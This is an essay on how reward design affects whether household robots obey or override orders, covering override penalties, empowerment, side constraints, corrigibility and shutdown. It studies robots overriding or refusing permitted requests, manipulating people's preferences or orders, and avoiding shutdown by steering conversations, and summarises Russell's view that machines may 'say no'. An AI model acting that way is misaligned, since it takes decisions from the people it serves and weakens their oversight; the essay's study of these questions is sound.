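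The robot can't infer how high the stakes are from a person's orders alone. The rescaling behind Theorem 5 implies that someone with stakes of 2 and a β of 2 gives orders in exactly the same way as someone with stakes of 20 and a β of 20. This ambiguity is harmless without a penalty, because the robot treats the two people alike, but a fixed penalty of 1.5 makes it obey one and overrule the other. A designer who sets c at 1.5 is therefore assuming something about how much the whole choice matters to the person, an assumption that the person's orders can't confirm.

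The designer can avoid this by making the penalty a fraction of what is at stake. If c is 75% of the difference in value between the options, it comes to 1.5 for the drinks and 15 for the flats, and the robot obeys in both cases. The units cancel out, so the designer no longer needs to know them. The penalty then works as a standard of proof. When there are two options, the robot may override only if it is more than 87.5% sure that the order is a mistake, whatever the order is about.

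That standard of proof seems too strict when the mistake would be fatal. In Grill's version of the bridge, the person about to cross has slightly misjudged how much weight it will bear. A robot that was 80% sure of the mistake would have to let them cross, just as it would have to let them have the coffee. A fixed penalty handles the bridge much better, but it would not protect Bob's refusal of a feeding tube. The value of keeping him alive would outweigh any penalty the designer had set with drinks in mind.

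The possible loss is death in both cases, but Bob is judging what his life is worth to him on these terms, while the person on the bridge is mistaken about engineering. So the penalty should probably depend on how central a decision is to someone's life, as well as on what they stand to lose. The robot can't infer how central each kind of decision is from a list of orders, so the designer would have to supply much of the moral judgment that the robot was supposed to learn.

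Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects to this kind of weighing altogether. Wright imagines declining a medical treatment for fear of the pain, despite knowing that the treatment would do more good than harm. A machine built to satisfy preferences might infer that the patient "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate them into it. If the patient strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the machine would at best treat them like a child who won't take her medicine. Wright wants a machine that respects the refusal first and then helps with the fear.

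An override penalty partly meets this objection because it gives weight to the person's choice itself, not just to the outcome. But the penalty is finite, so the robot will still override a refusal if the treatment is beneficial enough.

### Can the robot learn how much someone minds?

Russell's reply assumes that the robot can learn c the same way it learns a taste for tea, but in the repaired 2017 model it can't. In that model, people choose their orders as though the robot will carry them out. An order that the robot carries out incurs no penalty, so c doesn't appear in the formula for how likely each order is. Someone who would hate being overruled and someone who wouldn't care give the same orders equally often, so the robot's estimate of c stays where the designer set it.

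People may notice that the robot ignores them. Suppose someone knows that it will bring tea this time whatever they say, and having an order ignored counts as a loss of 1.5 for them. Saying "coffee" then gets them the same tea plus an override. By the same noise formula, they will say "coffee" only 32% of the time, even if they prefer coffee. The robot will record mostly orders for tea and become more confident that they like it. The more this person minds being overridden, the more often they will order tea, and the harder it will be to tell from their orders that they mind.

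Protests are better evidence, but they are also ambiguous. Someone who gets tea and asks again for coffee may love coffee, or may want the robot to do as it was told. The lottery experiment could separate these motives, but a household robot will rarely have two options that the person likes equally.

The robot may also doubt what people tell it. Russell points out that people can be wrong about their own preferences. Harriet, the person in his examples, might be convinced that she dislikes durian, a pungent fruit, and then find it sublime when someone slips some into her fruit salad. If a robot predicts that Harriet will stop minding an override after a week, it can discount her complaint for the same reason that it discounted her order. Russell would have the robot tactfully alert Harriet to a possible mistake, which is much better than doctoring her salad. But the reward would have to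 favour tact, and so far it only penalises overrides.

People also differ in how much they mind being overridden. Suppose that being overridden in itself makes three-quarters of users 0.2 worse off and the rest 3 worse off. The average loss is 0.9, less than the 1.07 that the robot expects to gain, so a robot that can't tell the two groups apart brings everyone tea. On balance, each override leaves most users 0.87 better off and the people who care most about deciding 1.93 worse off. As with the original theorem, an average gain can hide a large loss to a minority, and here the robot can't identify that minority from their orders.

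If the robot can influence people over time, the penalty also gives it a reason to make them less bothered by being overruled. It could overrule them in small ways until they got used to it, which would lower c for larger overrides. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists a general form of this as an open problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

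The obvious remedy is to let people choose how much the robot defers to them, on a setting that runs from "always do what I say" to "use your judgment". The experiments suggest that people would choose widely different settings. But if the robot treats the chosen setting as more evidence, it may infer that the person set the penalty for overriding commands too high, and act on a lower one. The setting works only if the designer makes it binding regardless of what the robot infers, which gives at least one of the person's instructions an authority that doesn't come from the reward.

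### Control today and control over a lifetime

Even a robot with the right figure for c would have to know whether it is protecting the person's control over this order or over their life as a whole. The two can conflict, as in the shoelace example. Someone who never ties their own laces will depend on the robot, so a robot that values their future independence has a reason to refuse the order.

Emma, the woman who orders her care robot to bring her alcohol, is a harder case. Suppose overriding her tonight counts as a loss of control of 1.5, and obeying would raise by 20 percentage points the chance that she ends up in a care home, where the staff would overrule ten of her orders, each with the same loss. The expected loss from obeying is 0.2 × 10 × 1.5 = 3, twice the loss from overriding her. A robot designed only to protect Emma's autonomy would therefore refuse her the drink. Raising c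 wouldn't change this, because c multiplies both losses.

Even if the designer penalised only the robot's own overrides and ignored the staff's, the robot might still override Emma now because it expected to overrule her more often if her health declined. To prevent this, the designer has to penalise the robot for overriding the order Emma has just given, and give it no credit for avoiding overrides later. Her autonomy is then no longer a quantity that the robot tries to maximise.

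There is a respectable argument for counting a person's future freedom as well as their present choice. Mill opposes nearly all paternalism, but he won't let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. Very few orders to a household robot give up freedom in that way. Ronald Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, describes autonomy as the right of competent adults to make decisions about the character of their lives for themselves. This is a long view of autonomy, but it is still a right to make the decisions, and it doesn't obviously permit someone else to make one now so that the person can make more later.

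Russell, the best-known advocate of learning the preference for autonomy, also doubts that people's preferences will be strong enough to protect it. *Human Compatible* predicts that machines may "say no" to protect people's independence and that "myopic, lazy humans may disagree." Each person may see no point in spending years learning skills that machines already have, but if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy. Russell thinks the solution is cultural, not technical, and would mean reshaping people's preferences on a global scale. This argument goes beyond paternalism because it rests partly on the good of others.

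A person could choose to have a robot put their long-term goals first. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing and accept that this could become paternalistic. They distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where others set those goals for them. Some users may want a system that simply follows instructions. On this view, the robot may refuse to tie someone's shoelaces if they have asked it to make them more independent, but not if they just want their shoes on.

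A fixed penalty on each override can also fail to account for their cumulative effect. Suppose a robot finds forty orders a day that it can improve on, and the benefit of each override slightly exceeds the penalty. The robot overrides all forty, and the person no longer runs their own day. A penalty that rose with each override would help, although the designer would have to decide how steeply it should rise.

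Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines that this could end with AI that acts in humanity's best interests and in effect places the whole human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't. The argument assumes that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. That is plausible for a whole life, but it doesn't follow that no reward could make up for being overridden about one cup of coffee. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that human agency needs separate protection. The robot's incentive to change how much people mind being overridden is a good reason to agree, because if agency counts only as much as people currently value it, the robot can easily weaken it by getting them to value it less.

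### Rewarding options instead of obedience

A robot can also take away a choice without disobeying anyone. It could let the coffee run out, so that the person asks for tea, and then bring the tea without incurring a penalty for disobedience. To prevent this, the designer has to protect the person's options as well as penalize disobedience.

Du and colleagues do this with a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures that the person can bring about. The robot's reward becomes:

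R = R_original + c_emp × E_human

R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c_emp is the weight given to that empowerment. The robot doesn't need to work out what the person wants. If heavy objects block a hallway, it can clear a path and let the person walk wherever they like, instead of picking a destination and carrying them there.

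Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where four heavy blocks trapped a person. A robot that inferred the person's goal always succeeded when it had only two candidate goals and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from its list, and to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. It sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no further clues. The empowerment robot, which protected the person's options, succeeded every time, but the person needed an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.57 with the goal-inferring robot at its best. Protecting options therefore slowed the person down when the robot could have inferred their goal, but helped a great deal when it couldn't.

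Empowerment captures the person's lack of control in the coffee case, which the obedience score misses. The original robot brings tea on the first order whatever the person says, so their control over the drink is 0 bits, even though O is 0.68. An obedient robot gives them 1 bit, the most possible with two drinks. But a robot that always brought the opposite drink would also give them 1 bit, as long as they could learn to ask for the drink they didn't want. Empowerment therefore protects people's influence over what happens without requiring the robot to follow their orders.

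Empowerment also treats options as interchangeable. If a person could choose between coffee and one other drink, a robot that threw out the coffee and stocked two herbal teas would raise the number of drinks from two to three, and the person's empowerment from 1 bit to about 1.6, but a coffee drinker would be worse off.

Later work tries to favour the options people care about. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures "effective empowerment", the influence that people have through the actions they actually tend to take. This directs the robot towards outcomes people are trying to reach, but it overlooks choices that never vary. Someone who orders coffee every day has no effective empowerment over their drink, so the measure would not fall if the robot ignored their orders. The paper also proves that maximising effective empowerment guarantees people a certain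 level of reward on average, but the proof assumes that they are equally likely to want every possible outcome, including those almost nobody wants.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. It trains them to hand back control when an important decision comes up, which is the opposite of what a fixed override penalty does. Simulated programmers' success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with these assistants than with a baseline trained on examples. This suggests that leaving people in charge need not make an assistant less useful. But a programmer who wants working code isn't asking for anything the assistant thinks is bad for them.

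In a shared home, giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated assistants that maximised one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues also point out that an outcome can remain possible while a person loses the power to bring it about. For example, a robot that decided when to serve coffee would leave coffee available but take the decision away from the user.

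The most serious problem for this approach is that people often want to close off options. Suppose someone tells a digital assistant to complete the sale of their house. The sale reduces the futures open to them from ten to four, so their empowerment falls from 3.3 bits to 2. If the assistant's reward includes 2 points for each bit, it will refuse unless the sale adds at least 2.6 points in other ways. The money from the sale might open up new options, so the result depends on what the designer counts and how far ahead the assistant looks. An assistant like this would also tend to resist orders to arrange a wedding, make a large gift to charity, or throw out the last packet of cigarettes. People shape their lives partly by giving up options, so a robot that stops them from doing so is also overriding their decisions.

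### Protecting life plans

*Beneficent Intelligence* handles the house sale better. It builds on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. It allows an AI system to reduce someone's options if the person can still live above a basic minimum and, for each of the best lives open to them before, still has one at least as good by their own considered values. Selling the house to move near the grandchildren easily meets both conditions. An assistant that blocked the sale to preserve options would not meet them, because it would close off the life the person wanted most.

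The framework also rates a life separately on each thing the person values, rather than combining everything on one scale. One life ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every rating and better on at least one. If good coffee and a good night's sleep were rated separately, neither drink would rank above the other, and the robot would have to leave both available. An override penalty can't work this way, because it subtracts c from the same total that includes the value of sleep.

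But these conditions protect considered life plans, and a five o'clock coffee is hardly part of anyone's. The framework's test for justified paternalism does more for the coffee drinker. Its example is someone so absorbed in conversation that they board the wrong train, and a friend who pulls them back onto the platform. Interfering with a competent adult in this way is justified only when all of these are true:

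- The one who interferes knows what the person would choose if they were well informed and thought it over.
- The person is unaware of some fact that would lead them to choose it.
- There is no way to tell them in the circumstances.
- The burden on them doesn't outweigh the risk of leaving them alone.

The robot that brings tea fails this test because it is only 77% sure what the person would prefer and could tell them the time instead. A larger benefit from the tea wouldn't excuse not telling them, whereas a large enough benefit always outweighs a fixed penalty. On this account, paternalism that fails the test is unjustified even if it turns out well.

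*Beneficent Intelligence* offers its definitions as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and does not currently propose automating them. A robot applying them would still have to infer the person's considered values from what they say and do. The model also covers only the person's capabilities at the time of the interaction, so it can't settle whether Emma's control over her life next year is a reason to refuse her a drink tonight.

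## Is a constraint of obedience more than a very large penalty?

If a robot still overrides some orders at a penalty of 1.5, its designer could raise the penalty to 15 or 1,500. At a high enough penalty the robot will stop disobeying altogether, and it may then seem to make no difference whether the designer used a penalty or a rule. Philosophers have argued about a similar question in ethics for about fifty years.

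### Constraints and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick contrasts two ways of caring about rights. Someone can aim to minimise violations, or they can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives an example in which someone can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth person. The goal of minimising killings favours killing the fourth person, but the side constraint forbids it.

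A robot can face the same choice about disobedience. Suppose its designer subtracts c for every order it fails to carry out. One evening the person, annoyed by the charger's noise, tells it not to recharge. The robot predicts that they will forget this and give it ten orders the next day, none of which it could carry out with a flat battery. It recharges, because that means failing one order instead of ten. Raising c doesn't help, just as it didn't when a robot refused Emma a drink to protect her later control. A robot under a side constraint would obey the order not to recharge.

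Nozick also discusses the legal distinction between property rules and liability rules. If a property rule protects your claim to something, nobody may take the decision about it away from you, even if they compensate you. A liability rule lets others decide without your consent as long as they compensate you for the loss. An override penalty works much like a liability rule, since the robot may choose the drink itself whenever the tea is good enough to outweigh the penalty. A constraint of obedience works like a property rule. Nozick suggests treating a liability rule as though it were a property rule when compensation is impossible or very difficult, which is roughly what a designer does by setting the penalty too high for any drink to outweigh.

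Nozick's main argument for side constraints is that nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others, because each person has only their own life. This argument doesn't by itself protect the coffee drinker, because bringing them tea doesn't sacrifice anyone for anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick wanted to rule out paternalism but saw that the argument does not do so by itself. A constraint of obedience therefore needs some other basis, such as Groll's claim that the person has authority over the decision.

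### Restating a rule as something to maximise

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To "consequentialize" another moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism agree with that theory about which acts are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry, the most general method is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of all the forbidden alternatives. If a theory forbids ever breaking a promise, its consequentialist counterpart ranks a world in which you break one below any in which you don't. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* similarly turns an absolute ban on lying into, roughly, the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to their own lies.

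If this always worked, a constraint of obedience would be an override penalty in different words. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that it doesn't always work. He counts a theory as consequentialist only if the right acts are always the ones that come top in exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and he proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- Two people with the same options ought to choose the same outcome (agent neutrality).
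- Everyone always has at least one permissible option (no moral dilemmas).
- If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one never becomes right while the other is still available (dominance).

Side constraints violate agent neutrality. In a home with two robots, for example, the kitchen robot might be able to stop the cleaning robot from disobeying two orders by disobeying one itself. A side constraint requires each robot to avoid its own disobedience, and no single ranking of outcomes can require this of both. This is a serious problem for a theory of what is good from everyone's point of view, but a minor one for a designer, who can give each robot its own reward and subtract only for that robot's disobedience.

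A harder case is a dilemma in which two residents give incompatible orders, so that a rule against all disobedience forbids everything the robot could do. Some philosophers reply to Brown that a ranking could be circular, with every option worse than some other, but a robot's rewards are numbers, which can't be ranked in a circle. In practice, a penalised robot would disobey whichever order carried the smaller penalty for disobedience, while the designer of a constrained robot would have to say in advance whose order counts.

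Brown's third condition rules out theories that permit any option that is good enough. Suppose someone asks for "a drink", and the robot may bring anything at least 80% as good as the best drink in the house. If cocoa is worth 120, tea 100 and coffee 80, the cutoff is 96, so tea is acceptable but coffee isn't. If the cocoa is replaced with something worth 60, the cutoff drops to 80 and coffee becomes acceptable, even though tea is still available. No fixed ranking of the drinks can produce both results.

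The simplest obedience rule covers one robot and one person, who gives one order at a time, always one the robot can carry out. This rule meets all three of Brown's conditions. If the designer ranks every outcome in which the robot obeys above every outcome in which it doesn't, a robot that maximises according to that ranking will always obey.

A philosopher might object that this gets the explanation backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the objection to W. D. Ross and others, who thought that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, rather than the reverse. Groll could similarly say that disobedience is bad because the decision belongs to the person. But designers can restate a rule for purely practical reasons, as the philosopher Seth Lazar does with his own non-consequentialist theory in order to apply decision theory to it under uncertainty.

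### How large is large enough?

A ranking puts obedience first without giving it a number, but a robot that maximises reward needs one. Under some assumptions, a finite penalty for disobedience is enough to make the robot obey every order.

Milli and colleagues assume in their general model that rewards are bounded and that later rewards count for less. Suppose that the reward at each step, before any penalty, lies between m and m + B, and that a reward t steps from now counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), a robot that receives the same reward r at every step has a total discounted reward of r/(1 − γ).

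Suppose that the robot is about to disobey an order and that it could obey this order and every later one.

- If it disobeys, the best it can hope for is the top reward at every step, minus at least one penalty: (m + B)/(1 − γ) − c.
- If it obeys now and always, the worst it can get is the bottom reward at every step, with no penalties: m/(1 − γ).

Obeying is therefore better whenever c is greater than B/(1 − γ). This holds whatever the robot believes about the person, because it compares the best case for disobedience with the worst case for obedience. The robot would bring the coffee even if it were certain that the person would prefer tea.

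For a choice between two drinks with no later consequences, B is 2 and γ can be 0, so any penalty above 2 is enough. If the robot looks ahead with γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed 200, because a single act of disobedience can bring benefits for a long time. If someone orders the robot to throw out a good mattress, refusing once could improve their sleep every night for years. A smaller penalty would not be enough in every home, since one override could conceivably lead to the best reward at every later step when obeying would have led to the worst.

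When the penalty exceeds this bound, a robot penalised for disobedience makes the same choices as a robot with no disobedient options. Both carry out every order and use what they know about the person's preferences only for matters that the orders leave open.

Unlike a constraint, though, a penalty requires the designer to know B, which depends on the most important thing the robot will ever handle. If the robot also signs leases, with 20 at stake, the bound rises from 200 to 2,000. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, both the person's weights and the features of the actions came from normal distributions, which have no largest value, so no finite penalty would have guaranteed obedience.

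The proof also assumes that the penalty falls only on the robot's own disobedience and that the robot can obey at every step. The second assumption fails for the robot with the charger, because obeying tonight makes it unable to obey tomorrow. The first would fail if a designer also penalised the robot when other people overruled Emma, because obeying her every time would no longer guarantee a total penalty of zero.

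### Revised penalties and misheard orders

So far the designer has fixed the penalty. If the robot learns the penalty instead, as Russell hoped it would, the penalty can fall below the 1.07 that the robot expects to gain by bringing tea. This can happen even if the robot isn't certain that the person doesn't mind being overridden. If it thinks an override has a 1% chance of harming the person by 100 and a 99% chance of doing no harm, the average harm is 1, so it overrides orders for coffee.

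A penalty for disobedience protects the person reliably only if the robot can't revise it, and the same is true of a constraint or a setting for how much the robot defers. A robot under the rule "obey competent adults" could escape the rule by lowering its estimate of someone's competence.

The two designs differ more sharply when the robot isn't sure what the person said. If it is 99% sure that it heard "coffee" and the penalty is 200, bringing coffee has an expected penalty of 2, as much as the right drink is worth. Asking the person to repeat the order might cut the chance of a mistake to 0.1%, which would lower the expected penalty by 1.8. The robot will therefore ask for confirmation of nearly every order. That would be tiresome, but the robot would keep working.

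A constraint that removes every action that might be disobedient would leave this robot with no permitted action, since it can't be certain which drink the person ordered. The designer would have to apply the constraint to something the robot can be certain about, such as its own transcript of what it heard. The robot's behaviour would then depend heavily on how it writes the transcript. In the coffee example, people say "tea" about 68% of the time. If the room is noisy and the sound alone favours "coffee" by only 60 to 40, a robot that combines the sound with what it expects people to say will assign a 59% probability to tea. It will bring tea and record that it obeyed. Tea may well be the best guess, but the robot's view of what people want has still influenced which order it follows. A designer could base the transcript on the sound alone, or have the robot ask when it is in doubt.

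### Quotas and warnings

Some designers might accept a few overrides but limit how often the robot makes them. Engineers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process, in which a system maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of some other quantity, such as the number of overrides, below a limit.

One common way to solve these problems is to turn the limit back into a penalty. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that once the designer fixes a multiplier for each limit, the problem becomes an ordinary one whose reward is the original reward minus the multiplier times the limited quantity. If the limited quantity is the number of overrides, the multiplier is the penalty per override. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method in which the software adjusts the multiplier during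 training, lowering it while the system stays within the limit.

But a penalty can't always reproduce a limit. Suppose the robot may override at most 10% of all orders, on average, and its estimates stay as they were for the first order. About 32% of orders are for coffee, and overriding one gains 1.07. The robot overrides all of the coffee orders if the penalty is below 1.07 and none if it is above. At exactly 1.07 it is indifferent, so the reward gives it no reason to stop at 10%. If the robot keeps no count of past overrides, the best policy within the limit is to override a little under a third of the coffee orders, chosen at random. This gains about 0.11 per order, compared with 0.34 without the limit.

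Ordinary decision problems always have a best policy that involves no randomness, but constrained ones may not. In the textbook result that *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) cites, the best policy randomises in only a limited number of situations. But someone who asks for coffee on two identical afternoons could still object to getting it on only one of them because the robot chose at random. A limit that allows some overrides also seems a poor way to respect a person's authority, since it permits the robot to disregard some of their commands. An obedience rule sets the limit at zero. It needs no randomness, and when the conditions of the proof hold, a large enough penalty produces the same behaviour.

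A designer might prefer the rule "override only after one warning", which requires the robot to remember whether a warning has been given. In most work on the subject, a reward depends only on the current situation and action, and is called a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward that picks out the right behaviour. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the robot's description of its situation includes only its position. Another requires the robot to choose between two actions in each of two situations, without choosing the same action in both.

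A household version of the second task shows why. Suppose someone orders coffee at four and again at six, and the robot should mention their sleep exactly once, at either time. The reward for speaking at six must be lower than the reward for staying silent if speaking only at four is to be better than speaking both times, but it must be higher if speaking only at six is to be better than never speaking. No reward can meet both conditions unless the robot's description of the situation at six includes whether it spoke at four.

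An ordinary reward can penalise overrides that come without a warning if the description of the situation records whether a warning was given. A constraint needs the same record, because a filter that checks only the current order and action can't distinguish a second request from a first. The need for memory therefore doesn't by itself favour constraints over penalties.

Other ways of specifying a task take past events into account. Reward machines track what has happened so far and change the reward accordingly, while linear temporal logic expresses rules about sequences of events, such as "no override before a warning". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that both can express some preferences between policies that Markov rewards can't. But when nothing is random, temporal logic can only sort policies into those that satisfy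 the rule and those that don't, so it can't rank a policy with one unwarned override above a policy with twenty.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. To choose a reward for a complicated rule about warnings, a designer might therefore have to know a good deal about the home where the robot will work. Plain obedience is easier, since a penalty above B/(1 − γ) works in every home where B and γ are the same and the robot can always obey.

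### When obedience outranks everything else

A designer who doesn't know B might skip the arithmetic and always put obedience first. Brown quotes the philosopher James Dreier's suggestion that absolute rules give violations a "lexically prior negative weight". The robot would then compare its options first by how likely they are to involve disobedience, and consider everything else only to break ties.

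If obedience has strict priority, other considerations matter only when the robot's options are exactly tied on obedience, and exact ties are rare. Suppose the robot can carry the coffee along a quiet corridor or past a sleeping baby, and the corridor's slightly uneven floor raises the chance of dropping the cup, and so failing to carry out the order, by one in a million. Under strict priority, the robot goes past the baby. It would also spend hours checking its joints before picking anything up, to make failure slightly less likely. An infinite penalty is even worse, because any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the robot couldn't tell a small risk of disobedience from a large one.

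| How the designer treats disobedience | Route, if both carry some risk and the quiet one carries a millionth more | Choice between a 1% and a 99% risk of disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 200 | Quiet corridor, since the extra risk costs 0.0002 | 1% |
| Infinite penalty | No preference | No preference |
| Strict priority | Past the baby | 1% |

A large finite penalty works best here. If it is above the bound, it rules out deliberate disobedience but still lets the robot accept small risks of disobeying by accident when it has good reason to. A constraint can also avoid the problem if it forbids only knowing disobedience and the ordinary reward covers accidents.

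Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights to rank five objectives. ("Corrigible" systems stay open to correction and shutdown by people.) In order of priority, the system should defer to the person, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. The deference term is +1 if the system waits for the person's approval and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off. In the earlier off-switch example, a robot that doubted the person's judgement did better by swapping the coffee for tea at once than by waiting (1.6 versus 1.26). A modest weight on deference would make waiting the better choice, and Nayebi's guarantee doesn't depend on how rational the person is.

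Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, but the system actually maximises a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ that are far enough apart. Acting without approval lowers the deference term from +1 to −1 and so loses 2α₁. The most that the system could gain in exchange is 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from low impact and 2Bα₅ from the task, where B is now the largest size that the task reward can have in either direction. Deference therefore wins if

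α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

This is the same reasoning as in the penalty bound, and it also requires the designer to know B. The proposal is more a carefully built set of large penalties than an alternative to them.

Nayebi proves that no single reward can make a system corrigible in every environment of a certain kind, including environments where the system can replace its reward with a larger one. This is a good reason for caution about the penalty bound, which assumes that the robot can't delete the penalty. But the five terms also add up to a single number, at least in the one-step version, so keeping them separate seems to matter mainly because designers can train and check each term on its own.

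The guarantee weakens gradually when the system learns these terms imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the chance of failure by a multiple of the errors in learning and planning, and this multiple shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. But multiplying every weight by ten doesn't improve the guarantee, because it also multiplies the effect of a mistake in any learned term by ten.

### Getting the person to order tea

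Penalties and constraints both apply only after a person gives an order. A robot that expects tea to be better for them than coffee can obey every order and still influence which drink they ask for. It might brew a fragrant pot of tea before they order, or bring up how they slept last night whenever they look towards the kitchen.

In the coffee example, an obedient robot earns 1.46 on average from the first order. If it made a well-timed remark that led everyone to ask for tea, it would earn 1.80. The difference of 0.34 is exactly the autonomy advantage that the robot gave up by obeying, and its obedience score would be a perfect 1. The one person in ten who prefers coffee would lose out just as before. A strict rule of obedience therefore gives the robot a reason to steer people, whereas a robot that is free to override can simply bring tea. The problem doesn't appear in the simplified 2017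 model, which assumes that nothing the robot does affects later situations.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study the problem for one particular order, the order to shut down. Their example is a chatbot whose designers trained it to keep people talking. It can avoid shutdown by ignoring the request and opening a new chat window, or by shaping the conversation so that the request never comes. They therefore add two requirements to obedience:

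- **Obedience:** if the person were to ask for shutdown, the system would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the person does ask whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off if the system stopped.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

Caution requires that stopping the system be harmless. Without this requirement, a robot that had quietly taken over someone's bills and medication could be perfectly obedient and never be told to stop, because stopping it would do too much damage. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three requirements benefits the person or at least does no harm on average. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the person says so and the system stops, so the result is at least as good as always stopping, which caution makes harmless. Obedience alone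 guarantees much less, and Nayebi shows that a system can be corrigible and still do harm on average.

Their definition of obedience is also stricter than O, which counts only the orders people actually give. Theirs also covers what the system would do if given an order, even if nobody ever gives it. Rewards capture this poorly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) revisits an example from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in a situation that neither ever reaches, so no Markov reward can favour one over the other. Similarly, if a robot always talked its owner out of asking for coffee, its reward would be the same whether or not it would have served coffee when asked.

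Carey and Everitt give another case in which good results hide disobedience. One version of their chatbot manipulates people into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it still shuts down exactly when they would be better off without it. But if someone's values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey them, the chatbot would leave them worse off than if it had shut down. A robot that reliably serves the right drink by disregarding orders is much like this chatbot.

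Even the three requirements together allow a good deal of manipulation. Carey and Everitt say that a system that meets them can't use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. It can still influence the person's mood, their preferences and the instructions they give about other things, as long as it does enough good that a vigilant person would let it continue. Their example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A household robot could make someone so anxious about their sleep that they gave up coffee. If they were better off overall with the robot than without it, they would have no reason to switch it off, and the robot would still meet the requirements.

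Nayebi's truthfulness term would stop the robot from lying about the coffee, but it checks only whether each thing the robot says is true. The robot could keep repeating a true statement, such as "You slept four hours last night," and still pass. It would also pass if it knew the coffee was decaffeinated, said nothing, and let the person choose tea.

Carey and Everitt propose that a system should maximise its reward only among policies that meet all three requirements: obedience, vigilance and caution. This is a true constraint, and it works by definition. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the person, so a designer would need to know the person's true preferences to apply them. A robot that had this knowledge would need orders much less. Carey and Everitt accept this and suggest approximations, such as training systems to explain the consequences of their plans.

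Another method, causal indifference, directly removes the robot's incentive to influence the order. The robot plans as if nothing it did could change which order it will receive, while preparing for each order it might get. It would keep both coffee and tea in the cupboard and gain nothing by steering anyone towards either. But Carey and Everitt note that it also has no incentive to inform the person properly. It has no reason to mention that it is after five and the coffee will keep them awake, a warning that even Mill would want it to give. A designer who wants the robot to give that warning once, without pressing the person to choose tea, has to specify separately what counts as fair advice.

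## If obedience is the rule, which orders may a robot still refuse?

A guide dog that obeyed every command would sooner or later lead its handler into traffic. Trainers therefore teach guide dogs to refuse unsafe commands, and hardly anyone thinks a dog wrongs its handler by refusing to step in front of a car. A strict rule of obedience would forbid a robot guide from refusing such a command, so the rule needs at least one exception. It is hard to write an exception that lets a robot refuse to lead someone into traffic without also letting it refuse to bring them coffee for the sake of their health.

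### Learning from guide dogs

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, challenged roboticists to build a machine that could do a guide dog's job. They call the ability to refuse at the right moment "intelligent disobedience", and they divide it into five steps:

1. The robot has standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, such as getting to the pharmacy.
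3. It infers how the handler plans to do this.
4. It checks whether the plan is consistent with both kinds of goal.
5. If the plan isn't consistent, the robot mediates by suggesting another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* gives an example that shows why the third step matters. A handler asks for a safe turn that leads to a crossing they can't manage. A robot that judged one order at a time would make the turn and then refuse at the crossing, but one that had inferred the plan could suggest a different route before the turn, while the handler still had several to choose from.

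The five steps describe how a robot reaches a refusal, but they don't limit what it may refuse. The 2017 robot could follow all five and still bring tea instead of the coffee the person ordered. Its standing goal is the person's welfare, coffee at five conflicts with that goal, and the robot mediates by overriding the order. Which orders it may refuse therefore depends on which standing goals the designer chooses and when mediation may end in an override.

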